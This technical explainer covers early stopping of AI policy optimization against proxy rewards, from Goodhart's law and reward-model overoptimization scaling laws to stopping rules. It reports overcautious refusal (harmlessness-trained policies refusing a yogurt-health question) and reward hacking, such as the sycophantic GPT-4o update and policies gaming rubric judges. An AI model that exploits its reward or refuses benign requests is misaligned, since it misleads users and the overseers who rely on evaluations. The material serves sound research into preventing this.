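# Early stopping of policy optimization against learned models and proxy objectives

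## What is early stopping against a proxy, and why is a validation set not enough?

Early stopping against a proxy means stopping an optimization before it finishes, because the quantity it maximizes is only a stand-in for the one that matters. The optimization usually changes a policy, which is a rule or model that chooses actions or produces outputs, such as a robot's controller or the language model behind a chatbot. Its designers have a true objective (the ground truth) that is expensive, slow or impossible to measure during training, so they optimize a measurable proxy objective instead. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the standard example. The company wants helpful and accurate answers, but only careful human checking can establish whether an answer has those qualities, so it trains a reward model to predict human preferences and optimizes against the predictions. In other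 settings, the proxy is the return a policy earns inside a learned dynamics model, which is trained on recorded data to predict the next state and reward after an action. In design problems, it is the output of a surrogate, a model trained on past measurements to predict the quality of, say, a protein sequence.

The optimizer, the algorithm that updates the policy, receives only the proxy's scores. Early on this does little harm, since outputs with high scores tend to be good. Later the policy often gets worse at the true objective while its proxy score keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimization and treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops tracking its goal once someone optimizes it hard enough. A stopping rule is meant to prevent this by using quantities observable during training to determine when to halt and which checkpoint (saved copy of the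 policy) to keep.

### Measuring and halting an optimization

Researchers usually measure how much optimization has taken place by the KL divergence of the current policy π from the reference policy π_ref, the policy before optimization. This is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over outputs y drawn from π, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Suppose the reference policy answers a question with A half the time and B half the time. A policy that answers B nine times in ten has a divergence of 0.9·ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. A policy that always answers B has a divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, the maximum possible for this question. A divergence budget is an upper limit on the KL divergence.

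The simplest optimizer is best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs from a fixed policy and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. If the proxy prefers B in the example above and n is 4, A is kept only when all four draws are A, which happens one time in sixteen. B's share rises to 15/16, and the divergence is about 0.46 nats. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula log n − (n−1)/n for policies with so many possible outputs that ties practically never occur. The formula gives 0.64 nats for n = 4 and about 10 nats for n = 60,000. When outputs repeat, as in the two-answer example, the true divergence is lower, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives upper bounds that account for this. Best-of-n is a mild optimizer because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Reinforcement learning,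 which repeatedly updates the policy's parameters in the direction of higher scores, can move much further from the original policy.

What early stopping limits depends on the method. Best-of-n leaves the policy unchanged, so the stopping rule limits the search by setting n, the number of candidates. In reinforcement learning against a reward model, or gradient-based optimization of a design against a surrogate, the rule limits the number of optimization steps. With a learned dynamics model, the length of each simulated trajectory can also be limited. The model takes its own predicted state as the next input, so an early error carries over into every later prediction, and ending the trajectory after a few steps reduces the number of predictions affected. The policy can still receive any number of updates from these short trajectories, so the number of updates may need a separate limit.

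### Early stopping in supervised learning

Early stopping comes from supervised learning, where a network trained on labelled examples eventually begins to fit peculiarities of those examples that do not recur elsewhere. *Automatic Early Stopping Using Cross Validation* (Prechelt, 1998) describes the textbook remedy. The method splits the data, for instance two to one, into a training set and a validation set. It trains the network on the first and measures the error on the second every few epochs (passes through the training data). It stops as soon as the validation error is higher than at the previous check, and keeps the weights from that previous check.

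Real error curves are bumpier than textbook ones. One network that Prechelt trained to classify glass samples went through 16 local minima in validation error before severe overfitting began near epoch 400, with the best at epoch 205. Stopping shortly after the first deep minimum, at epoch 45, would have left validation error 1.1% higher but saved most of the training time. Prechelt therefore compared rules that tolerate temporary rises. One stops when validation error exceeds its lowest value so far by a set percentage. Another divides that excess by the rate at which training error is still improving, so it tolerates a larger excess when training error is falling quickly. A third stops when validation error has risen in several successive five-epoch strips, however small the rises. A similar modern rule is "patience", which the Deeplearning4j documentation page *Early Stopping* defines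 as stopping when the best validation score has not improved for N epochs in a row.

Prechelt's rules all return the weights with the lowest validation error, whenever they stop, and the choice among them mostly affected training time. Over 1,296 training runs on 12 problems, the slowest rules took about four times as long to train and gave about 4% lower test error.

Early stopping on a validation set relies on the data being representative. Prechelt's *Early Stopping* states that validation error is then an unbiased estimate of real performance. This condition is easy to meet in supervised learning because training changes neither the source of the cases the network will face nor the correctness of the validation labels. When a policy is optimized against a proxy, training changes the cases the policy faces, and the proxy's scores do not stay as accurate.

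### Why low held-out error is not enough

A team could build a validation set by holding out some of the data behind the proxy, such as a tenth of its human comparisons, and checking that the reward model predicts them. This measures the proxy's error on outputs from whichever policy produced the data. The optimizer then shifts the policy towards outputs with higher scores, and an output can score high because it is good or because the proxy overrates it. The optimizer cannot distinguish the two cases, so it makes both more common. The proxy's average error on the policy's outputs can therefore grow even though the proxy has not changed.

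Suppose a reward model scores 999 out of every 1,000 of the reference policy's outputs perfectly but gives the remaining one, a worthless answer, the top score. Its accuracy on held-out outputs is 99.9%. Best-of-4 sampling picks a worthless answer in 0.4% of cases, while best-of-1,000 picks one in 63%. The held-out accuracy is the same in both cases because it is measured on the reference policy's outputs rather than on the ones that best-of-n sampling selects.

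*Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues, 2018) argues that cross-validation is not enough for a learned dynamics model. Its reason is that supervised learning can be expected to make the model accurate on states from the same distribution as the data, but policy optimization steers towards regions where data are scarce and the model is wrong. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language-model training, describes the same drift into outputs that the evaluator's training data barely covered.

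Selecting for error does not by itself make the true reward fall, though. Gao and colleagues consider the case where the proxy equals the true reward X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. The expected true reward then rises linearly with the proxy score, with slope Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)). If the variances are equal, half of every gain in the proxy score is real on average, however high the score climbs. The proxy overstates the gains, but the true reward is still expected to rise, so there is no reason to stop. For it to fall, the errors must either be rare and large, as in the example of the worthless answer, or grow as the policy moves away from the data. The average error on the old distribution does not distinguish these cases.

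Held-out accuracy can be used to rule out a bad reward model, but it can't be used to decide when to stop training against a decent one. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust to optimization, whatever their combination of size and training data. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared reward models' scores on an accuracy benchmark with the quality of policies trained against them using a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Low scores roughly predicted poor policies, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good ones. Policies were significantly worse when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy or had been trained on different prompts.

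The other way to adapt the method is to hold out prompts, so that the proxy grades the policy's answers to questions it never trained on. This would expose a policy that had memorized its training prompts, but not the proxy's own mistakes, because the same proxy grades the held-out answers. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes this problem from overfitting, where the training and held-out curves measure the same task on different data. In overoptimization, the policy does improve at the proxy, but the proxy was never quite the right metric. An experiment by Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, supports this. They trained language models against a cheap AI judge that graded answers by a list of criteria, and every 20 steps they had the same judge grade answers to benchmark questions from outside the training data. Its scores on those questions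 kept rising after a stronger judge's scores had peaked.

### The peak leaves no mark on the proxy's curve

The proxy's own curve need not flatten or wobble when the true objective peaks. *Critical-State RL* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows why with a toy calculation in which a single parameter θ grows during training. The proxy is 1 − e^(−θ), which always rises, and the true objective is 1 − e^(−θ) − cθ, where c is a hidden penalty for moving away from the start. The true objective peaks where the proxy's slope, e^(−θ), has fallen to c, at θ = −ln c. Because the proxy doesn't depend on c, raising c from 0.08 to 0.45 moves the peak from step 22 to step 2 without changing the training curve.

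Chen and colleagues also tried a patience rule on this toy, with c = 0.15 and some noise in the evaluations. Applied to the true objective, the rule stopped at step 9.2 on average, close to the real peak at step 10. Applied to the proxy, it stopped at step 19.0, when the curve had become flat enough for noise to hide further gains. Stopping late made little difference to the true score (0.547 against 0.560), but only because of this particular value of c. With c = 0.45, the true objective is back at its starting value by about step 10, so the proxy rule, which would still stop at step 19, leaves a policy worse than the untrained one. The toy assumes a linear penalty, which nobody has fitted to a real system. Real reward models have the same problem, however. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the proxy score eventually grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence,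 and nothing in it showed that the true score had begun to fall.

A stopping rule therefore needs either information from a source other than the proxy's curve or an assumption about the proxy's errors.

### What can stand in for the truth

Sometimes the true objective can't be measured until the policy is in use. The decision of when to stop then depends entirely on an assumption about how far the proxy can differ from the true objective. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, for instance, derives a stopping method that provably avoids the decline in the true objective, but the guarantee holds only if its assumption about the proxy is correct.

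More often a team can run a few checks against the real objective. *EvalStop* (2026), which concerns sharing computing power among many training jobs, shows why these checks matter. In its representative run, the training loss and the reward model's score both keep improving while the real evaluation peaks and then degrades. A scheduler that relied on the first two would give more processors to a job it should end. The checks are periodic and noisy, so the team again faces Prechelt's problem of distinguishing a temporary dip from a lasting decline, but each measurement now takes substantial resources.

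The remaining possibility is a second imperfect proxy, such as the stronger judge in the experiment by Yang and colleagues. It cost 20 times as much as the training judge, so they used it only periodically, and they state that it is not ground truth. They look only at whether the two judges' curves diverge, not at the size of the gap. They reason that a constant bias could shift a curve but could not bend it downwards, though they concede that a judge whose errors change along with the policy could do so.

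A second proxy is useful to the extent that its mistakes differ from those of the first. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), for example, policies trained to put harmlessness first refused to answer a question about the health benefits of yogurt. The training reward model rewarded the refusal, but a held-out reward model penalized it.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the offline evaluations generally looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI's trials relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also added to the training reward. None of the pre-launch evaluations tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched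 the update on the strength of the evaluation and trial results. It began withdrawing the update on April 28, three days after the launch.

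## How does true performance change as a proxy is optimized harder?

Measuring true performance throughout optimization would take far more human judgements than most teams can afford. Gao and colleagues instead used a large reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, scored 100,000 pairs of answers, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair counted as the preferred one. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these comparisons, then optimized a language model against each proxy. Because the gold model could score new answers at little cost, they could keep measuring the true objective after it peaked and began to fall.

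### The two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. One formula fitted best-of-n sampling and another fitted reinforcement learning:

- Best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations of the gold score, and the logarithm is natural. The coefficient a governs the improvement and b governs the decline, and both depend on the proxy.

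The researchers chose these formulas by trying several and keeping the ones that fitted best, not by deriving them from theory. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so they doubt that it holds near the start. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, but it successfully predicted the gold scores of a new experiment that went up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

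Optimizing against larger proxies gave better true performance. The coefficient b fell smoothly as the proxy's parameter count grew, and in reinforcement learning the coefficient a could be the same for every proxy size. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but true performance peaked at almost the same divergence for both. The comparison covers only these two policy sizes.

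The curves are averages over many prompts, and the curve for a single prompt can look quite different. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and scored −0.34, while the best of 30,000 was about a pothole and scored 0.55.

### The location and height of the peak

True performance peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2b·d, so the peak is at d* = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·log d − b, so the peak is at d* = exp(a/b − 1), where the gain is b·d*. Squaring d* gives the divergence at the peak in nats.

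To illustrate with invented coefficients, best-of-n with a = 1 and b = 0.3 peaks at d* = 1.67, which is a divergence of 2.78 nats or n of about 43, with a gain of 0.83. Reinforcement learning with a = 1 and b = 0.5 peaks at d* = 2.72, which is 7.39 nats, with a gain of 1.36. Because the coefficients are invented, the difference between the two gains isn't meaningful. Gao and colleagues did find, however, that reinforcement learning uses far more divergence than best-of-n.

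Both curves are fairly flat near the top, so the stopping point does not have to be exact. In the best-of-n example, n = 10 (half the peak's divergence) gives a gain of 0.76, and n = 700 (twice the peak's divergence) gives 0.69. In the reinforcement learning example, stopping at half the peak's divergence loses 5% of the peak gain, and stopping at twice loses 8%. But whatever the coefficients, best-of-n has lost its entire gain at four times the peak's divergence, and reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times.

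In reinforcement learning, the peak's position depends exponentially on a/b, so small errors in either coefficient can move it far. If b were 0.45 instead of 0.5, the peak would shift from 7.4 to 11.5 nats. The same 10% reduction in the best-of-n example shifts it only from 2.8 to 3.4. But a team that stopped at 7.4 nats when the real peak was at 11.5 would lose only about 2% of the available gain, because the curve is flat near the peak.

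Fitting a and b is harder because it requires measurements of the true objective. Gao and colleagues had those measurements only because their true objective was itself a model. They also looked for a formula for the proxy's own scores but could not find one that fit satisfactorily.

### Why the divergence enters as a square root

The early part of the curve has a simple explanation, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove in a few lines. Suppose the true reward r of the reference policy's outputs follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let K be the KL divergence of the optimized policy. A standard inequality states that the average of any quantity f under the optimized policy is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the reference policy. Set f = t(r − μ), where t is any positive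 number. For a normal distribution the logarithm then equals t²σ²/2, and dividing by t gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The choice of t that makes this bound tightest is √(2K)/σ, which gives

gain ≤ σ√(2K).

Half a nat can therefore buy at most one standard deviation of improvement, and doubling the improvement takes four times the divergence. This holds even for an optimizer that sees the true reward, so diminishing returns in K are not in themselves a sign that the proxy is failing. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves the bound for any reward whose distribution has sub-Gaussian tails, meaning that extreme values are about as rare as under a normal distribution or rarer. The bound is only a ceiling, however. It explains why true performance cannot rise faster than √K, but not why it falls. (Aouad and colleagues also derive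 a ceiling that depends on the amount of preference data.)

### When true performance does not have to fall

Optimizing a proxy harder does not always make true performance decline eventually. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a trivial counterexample, a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant. This proxy scores every output incorrectly but ranks them all correctly, so best-of-n never causes a decline. Wang and colleagues therefore go too far when they call the eventual drop in quality "a structural guarantee" of optimizing a simplified objective.

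Random error in the proxy need not make true performance decline either. When the proxy equals a normally distributed true reward plus independent normal noise, the true reward rises on average by a fixed fraction of any gain in the proxy score. The table shows this for best-of-n when the true reward and the noise both have a standard deviation of 1.

| n | Gain in proxy score | Gain in true reward | Gain if selecting on the true reward |
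|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

At every n, the noise removes 29% of the improvement that a perfect proxy would have given, so more search always improves true performance. In the fitted curves, noise of this kind lowers a but leaves b at zero.

Gao and colleagues' measured curves did fall, so they concluded that their proxies also had other kinds of error. They attribute the decline mainly to the proxy's failure on outputs unlike those in its training data. For instance, if longer answers are always better in that data, a reward model may learn to reward length without limit, and optimization will then produce answers well past the length at which longer stops being better.

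*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four possible shapes for the true performance curve under best-of-n and similar methods: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and immediate decline. It presents a theorem that the curve can turn at most once. If that were true, performance that rose and then fell would never recover, which would support stopping at the first sustained drop. But the theorem allows any bounded true reward, and it fails for some of them. Suppose the only good outputs are those between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles of the proxy's ranking and those above the 99.999th. The chance of picking a good one is about 10% for a single draw, 90% for best-of-100, 10% again for best-of-10,000 and nearly 100% for best-of-1,000,000. A single turn follows only if true quality changes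 direction at most once as the proxy's ranking rises. This is plausible for an average over many prompts, but the question about holes and water suggests that it can fail for a single prompt.

Sometimes true performance does not improve even at first. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), the proxy reward for a legal reasoning model rose from −0.5 to 1.7 over about 15,000 reward calls, while the true reward stayed near zero. Early stopping would not have helped, because no checkpoint was much better than the starting model.

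### Heavy-tailed errors

The reassuring result for normal noise depends on large errors being extremely rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when they are not. The paper calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t > 0, and light-tailed otherwise. Incomes and financial returns are familiar heavy-tailed examples.

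If the proxy's scores are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can reach any average proxy score at a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. For a high threshold t, the policy can raise the total probability of outputs scoring above t to 1/t. These outputs then contribute at least 1 to the average score, because each scores more than t. If scores above t originally had probability 1/t³, then at t = 1,000 the policy now produces such an output once in 1,000 times instead of once in a billion, and the divergence is only 0.013 nats. At t = 1,000,000, it is under 0.00003 nats. For a standard normal distribution, the same change requires more divergence as the threshold rises, about 2.5 nats at t = 5 and 5 nats at t = 10.

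When the proxy is heavy-tailed because of its errors, this policy has an excellent proxy score but roughly the same true performance as the reference policy, since the two behave identically almost all of the time. Kwa and colleagues argue that a limit on KL divergence cannot exclude such a policy, however small the limit. They do not claim that training would necessarily find one.

They prove a similar result for a cruder kind of optimization, which keeps only outputs scoring above a threshold. If the error is independent of true quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the threshold rises, the average true quality of the surviving outputs returns to that of the reference policy. Nearly every very high score then comes from a huge error, so the score carries no information about quality. If the error is independent and its tail is light enough, average true quality instead rises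 without limit, provided true quality has no upper bound.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimizing the measure further does not help the true goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that, in their setting, the tail distribution of the discrepancy between goal and measure determines which form applies.

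Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 sequences generated by a chat model. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, and one was ambiguous. Because sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also searched directly for sequences with very high rewards. The highest-reward sequence they found was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats, while gaining less than 0.03 in reward. Neither test rules out heavy tails in regions it did not reach, but the evidence suggests that the tails are light.

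### Errors that depend on quality

Gao and colleagues measured a decline in true performance, even though the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seem light-tailed, and light-tailed error does not cause a decline when it is independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent, and that the outputs a reward model overrates most tend to be bad.

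Independence is a strong assumption. If the error is independent of quality, a better output is at least as likely to win a best-of-n selection as a worse one, so the selected outputs cannot be worse on average than the reference policy's, whatever the tails look like. If a best-of-n policy does end up worse than the reference policy, that is evidence that the errors depend on quality, as when worthless answers get top scores.

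Strong selection on a proxy can yield lower true quality than moderate selection, even when the proxy is unbiased and has no heavy tails. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true quality is standard normal and the proxy's error averages zero at every level of quality. The proxy is exactly right about outputs more than one standard deviation from the mean, but its errors on the mediocre outputs in between are normal with a standard deviation of 2. Average true quality is 0.74 among outputs with a proxy score above 1, but only 0.32 among those scoring above 4, because a mediocre output with a large positive error is much more common than a truly exceptional one. At extreme thresholds the average rises again towards 1, the top of the mediocre range, and not to 0 as the paper states.

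*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption. In one of its examples, large errors tend to occur where the true value is low, and optimization drives the true value to zero. The decline is faster when the error has a lighter tail, the reverse of what the independent case would suggest. Predicting the curve therefore requires knowing both how often the proxy makes large errors and which outputs it makes them on.

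### The same pattern without a reward model

Gao and colleagues used reward models and two optimizers, but later experiments found the same rise and fall in true performance in quite different set-ups. Direct alignment algorithms, of which Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is the best known, skip the reward model and train the policy directly on human comparisons. They make the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one, using the reference policy as the baseline.

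In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues used three of these algorithms to train models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They set the constraint on divergence at seven strengths and used GPT-4 to judge how often a model's summary beat the one in the dataset. As divergence grew, win rates rose and then fell. Under loose constraints, the best results often came after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model began to deteriorate almost at once. The largest showed little or no decline with IPO, an algorithm whose loss aims for a fixed margin between the two answers instead of rewarding an ever larger one.

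Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about equally well, and that is the form of their best-of-n formula. The data support a win rate that rises and then falls as d increases, but they are not enough to determine which formula describes the curve.

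Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little a set of comparisons constrains the policy. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the data compare only the first two, with each preferred once. If the reference policy gives those two equal probability, any trained policy that also does so minimizes the DPO loss. A policy that gives them 50% each is optimal, but so is one that gives them 1% each and the remaining 98% to the third answer, which never appears in the data. In a small simulated task, all three algorithms shifted substantial probability to sequences that were absent from the data.

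Among models of the same size, neither a model's loss nor its accuracy at ranking preferred answers above rejected ones was clearly related to its win rate, so these training statistics could not be used as a warning.

### Rubrics, and what dropping criteria changed

The experiment by Yang and colleagues shows the pattern with another kind of proxy, a weaker AI judge that graded answers against a rubric. The medical rubrics had about 30 criteria each, and many were generic, such as being well organized, so a policy can satisfy them with a template whatever the question. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model and tested it on 1,000 difficult health questions. The gold score, which came from a stronger judge, peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined. The training judge's score kept climbing, to 72%, and the gap between the two widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. On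 science questions, the gold score fell much further, from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. Late in that run, every answer reached the maximum length.

Yang and colleagues then tried removing a random part of each rubric at every training step. They scored all answers to a prompt with the same reduced rubric, so the scores remained comparable, and they always used the full rubric for evaluation. The removal was meant to keep a template aimed at one criterion from earning a reward every time.

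| 8-billion-parameter model | Medical: peak gold score | Medical: average, steps 400–600 | Science: peak gold score | Science: average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% of criteria dropped | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% of criteria dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropping criteria barely changed the peak, but it reduced the later decline. On science questions, the gold score fell from its peak by 21.5 points with the full rubric and by 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. On the medical task, dropping 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that makes an answer good. Removing groups of similar criteria together generally worked better than removing criteria one by one, which could leave a near-duplicate that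 still rewarded the same trick.

The medical results are less certain than the science results. Nearly every figure comes from a single training run, but Yang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model twice on the medical task with half the criteria dropped. The full rubric averaged 23.2% over the late window. One of the two runs averaged 26.2%, the largest medical improvement they report, and the other averaged 23.1%. Differences of 1 or 2 points on this task could therefore be chance, but the collapse on science questions is too large to explain that way.

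The best variant on science questions, which dropped about half the criteria and removed similar ones together, averaged only about 59% over the late window. The run with the full rubric had peaked more than 8 points higher. That peak somewhat overstates the run's performance because it is the highest of about 30 noisy evaluations, but the gap is large enough that stopping at the right time would have helped more than changing the reward.

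## Can a stopping point be computed from a bound on the proxy's error?

A team rarely knows which outputs its proxy overrates, so it can't predict where true performance will peak. But it may be willing to assume a limit on how much the proxy differs from the true objective. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from this kind of assumption.

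### Policies as points in a polytope

The theory covers environments with a finite number of actions and states (the situations a policy can be in). It describes a policy by its occupancy measure η, which records how often the policy takes each action in each state:

η(s, a) = Σ γ^t · P(state s and action a at step t)

The sum runs over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight.

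Each time the policy takes action a in state s, it earns the reward R(s, a). Its expected return, the discounted total of these rewards, is therefore the sum of η(s, a)·R(s, a) over all states and actions, or η·R. The return is linear in η, so a policy whose occupancy measure is halfway between those of two other policies has a return halfway between their returns.

No entry of η can be negative, and the visits to each state must equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals, which gives one linear equation per state. The possible occupancy measures therefore form a polytope, the many-dimensional counterpart of a polygon. Each corner is the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in a given state. Because the return is linear in η, at least one corner is optimal.

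A simple case is a policy that answers a single question with A, B or C. There is one state and one step, so the occupancy measure is the three answer probabilities. They add up to 1, which makes the polytope a triangle. Its corners are "always A", "always B" and "always C", and the policy that picks each answer with equal probability is at the centre.

### Why the true reward rises and then falls

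Two rewards can differ, for instance by a constant, and still rank all policies identically. Karwowski and colleagues remove such differences by projecting each reward onto the directions in which the occupancy measure can move. For a single question, this means subtracting the average score. They then measure disagreement by the angle θ between the projected rewards, which rank all policies identically at 0° and in opposite orders at 180°. For a single question, the cosine of θ is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of scores, with every answer counted equally.

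Steepest ascent moves the occupancy measure in the possible direction that raises the proxy return fastest. Inside the polytope, this is the direction of the projected proxy. If θ is below 90°, every such move also raises the true return. Eventually some action's probability reaches zero, so the path has to turn and follow the boundary. If the new direction is more than 90° from the true reward, the true return falls while the proxy return keeps rising.

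Suppose the proxy scores the three answers 10, 6.5 and 0, but their true values are 8.2, 10 and 0. The angle between these rewards is 30°.

| Stage | A | B | C | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 33% | 33% | 33% | 5.5 | 6.1 |
| C reaches zero | 61% | 39% | 0% | 8.6 | 8.9 |
| Proxy optimum | 100% | 0% | 0% | 10.0 | 8.2 |

Up to the boundary, the policy mostly learns to avoid C, and this increases both rewards. After that, it can only replace B with A, which increases one reward and decreases the other.

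### The stopping rule

A team that sees only the proxy can't know that B is the best answer, but it can calculate whether a true reward within θ = 30° of the proxy could favour B. Let α be the angle between the next step and the proxy. The least favourable true reward is then at an angle of α + θ from the step. If this angle exceeds 90°, the step would lower that reward. The step is therefore safe for every true reward within the bound only if α is at most 90° − θ, or equivalently if cos α is at least sin θ.

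The proxy supplies cos α. It is the gain in proxy return per unit of distance moved in the polytope, divided by the length of the projected proxy reward. Writing J for the proxy return and ‖MR‖ for that length, the rule is to stop before the first step for which

(J_next − J_now) / ‖η_next − η_now‖ < sin θ · ‖MR‖.

The pseudocode in the paper prints this inequality the wrong way round, but the theorem and its corollary have it right.

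With θ = 30°, the threshold is sin 30° = 0.5. In the example, the edge from B to A lies at 70° to the proxy, and cos 70° is only 0.34, so optimization stops at the boundary with a true return of 8.9. If B's proxy score were 3.5 instead of 6.5, the edge would lie at 50°, with a cosine of 0.64. Optimization would then continue, because a true reward would have to be more than 40° from the proxy to favour B.

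Theorem 1 in the paper states that the inequality holds for a step if and only if the step would lower the return under some reward within an angle θ of the proxy. The theorem allows any θ up to 180°, but the equivalence fails above 90°. On a steepest-ascent path, the gain per unit of distance never increases, so once it drops below the threshold it stays there. Karwowski and colleagues conclude that the stopping point has the best worst-case true return on the path. This doesn't quite follow, because the reward whose return would fall on the next step need not be the one with the lowest return so far. The guarantee that no candidate reward's return has fallen before the stop does not depend on this conclusion.

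The rule can also handle a rare error like the earlier one, where one worthless answer in 1,000 gets the top score. Suppose the reference policy gives all 1,000 answers equal probability, their true values are spread evenly from 0 to 0.999, and the proxy errs only on the worst, which it scores 1. The angle between the true and proxy rewards is only 6.3°. Steepest ascent eliminates answers from the bottom of the proxy's ranking, and the average true value rises from 0.50 to 0.95 by the time about 77 are left. It then falls to zero as the policy shifts all its probability to the worthless answer. Given the correct angle, the rule stops with 228 answers left and an average true value of 0.92, which is 93% of the available improvement.

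### How much reward the rule gave up

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments: grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, grids with a cliff the agent could fall off, branching trees, and environments with random transitions between up to 512 states. In each environment, they drew two random rewards, treated one as the true reward, and blended it with the other in different proportions to make ten proxies.

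They calculated the best policy under progressively weaker pressure to act randomly, rather than following a training run step by step. They expect these policies to trace roughly the same path as steepest ascent. One version added a bonus for randomness to the reward, and the other made each action's probability grow exponentially with its expected return.

The true reward peaked and then dropped in 19.3% of the 30,400 cases. In a separate set of runs, proxies further from the true reward tended to produce larger drops (a correlation of 0.29) and earlier peaks (−0.34). The number of states made no significant difference. These frequencies depend on how the researchers generated the rewards, and a random blend may not resemble a proxy that someone designed or trained.

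With the rule in place, the drop disappeared in every case except 320 in which the software failed numerically. This confirms the theorem, but a rule that allowed no optimization would also eliminate the drop, so the true reward lost by stopping is more informative. The table gives this loss as a percentage for the method with the randomness bonus. The other method gave similar figures.

| Environment | Average loss | Median loss |
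|---|---|---|
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |
| Trees | 20% | 10% |
| Grids | 29% | 21% |
| Grids with a penalty-free path | 41% | 36% |
| Grids with a cliff | 44% | 44% |

In about four cases out of five the true reward never dropped, so stopping could only lose reward or make no difference. Even where it did drop, stopping often lost more reward than it saved. Karwowski and colleagues fitted a line to those cases, and it crosses from loss to gain at a drop of about 0.21, on a scale where the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. Individual cases vary widely around the line, from losing all of the true reward to gaining more than 60%.

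The losses occur because the rule guards against every candidate reward at once. In the three-answer example, the rewards within 30° of the proxy span 60°, and only the 10° at one end favour B. The rule stops because of that sixth of the range, and if the true reward lies anywhere else, stopping forgoes an improvement. The losses were smaller when θ was small. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method when avoiding a decline matters more than achieving high performance.

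The stopped policy is also likely to be quite random. The path reaches a boundary when one action's probability hits zero, but the policy may still be using many other actions. In the example, the stopped policy answers B 39% of the time. A reader commenting on the LessWrong summary of *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* pointed out that this randomness could make an agent unpredictable, and that a guarantee about expected return still allows poor individual runs.

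### When the assumptions fail

The guarantee holds only if θ is large enough. If the team in the example had assumed 15°, the threshold would have been 0.26 instead of 0.5. The rule would have accepted the exchange of B for A, and the true return would have fallen from 8.9 to 8.2, as it does without a rule. An overestimate is safe but can make the rule stop optimization too early. At 45°, the threshold is 0.71, and the rule would reject even the edge at 50°.

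The optimizer matters less, because every step the rule accepts is safe even if the optimizer's gain per unit of distance rises and falls instead of steadily declining. In that case, though, the rule may stop at a poor point.

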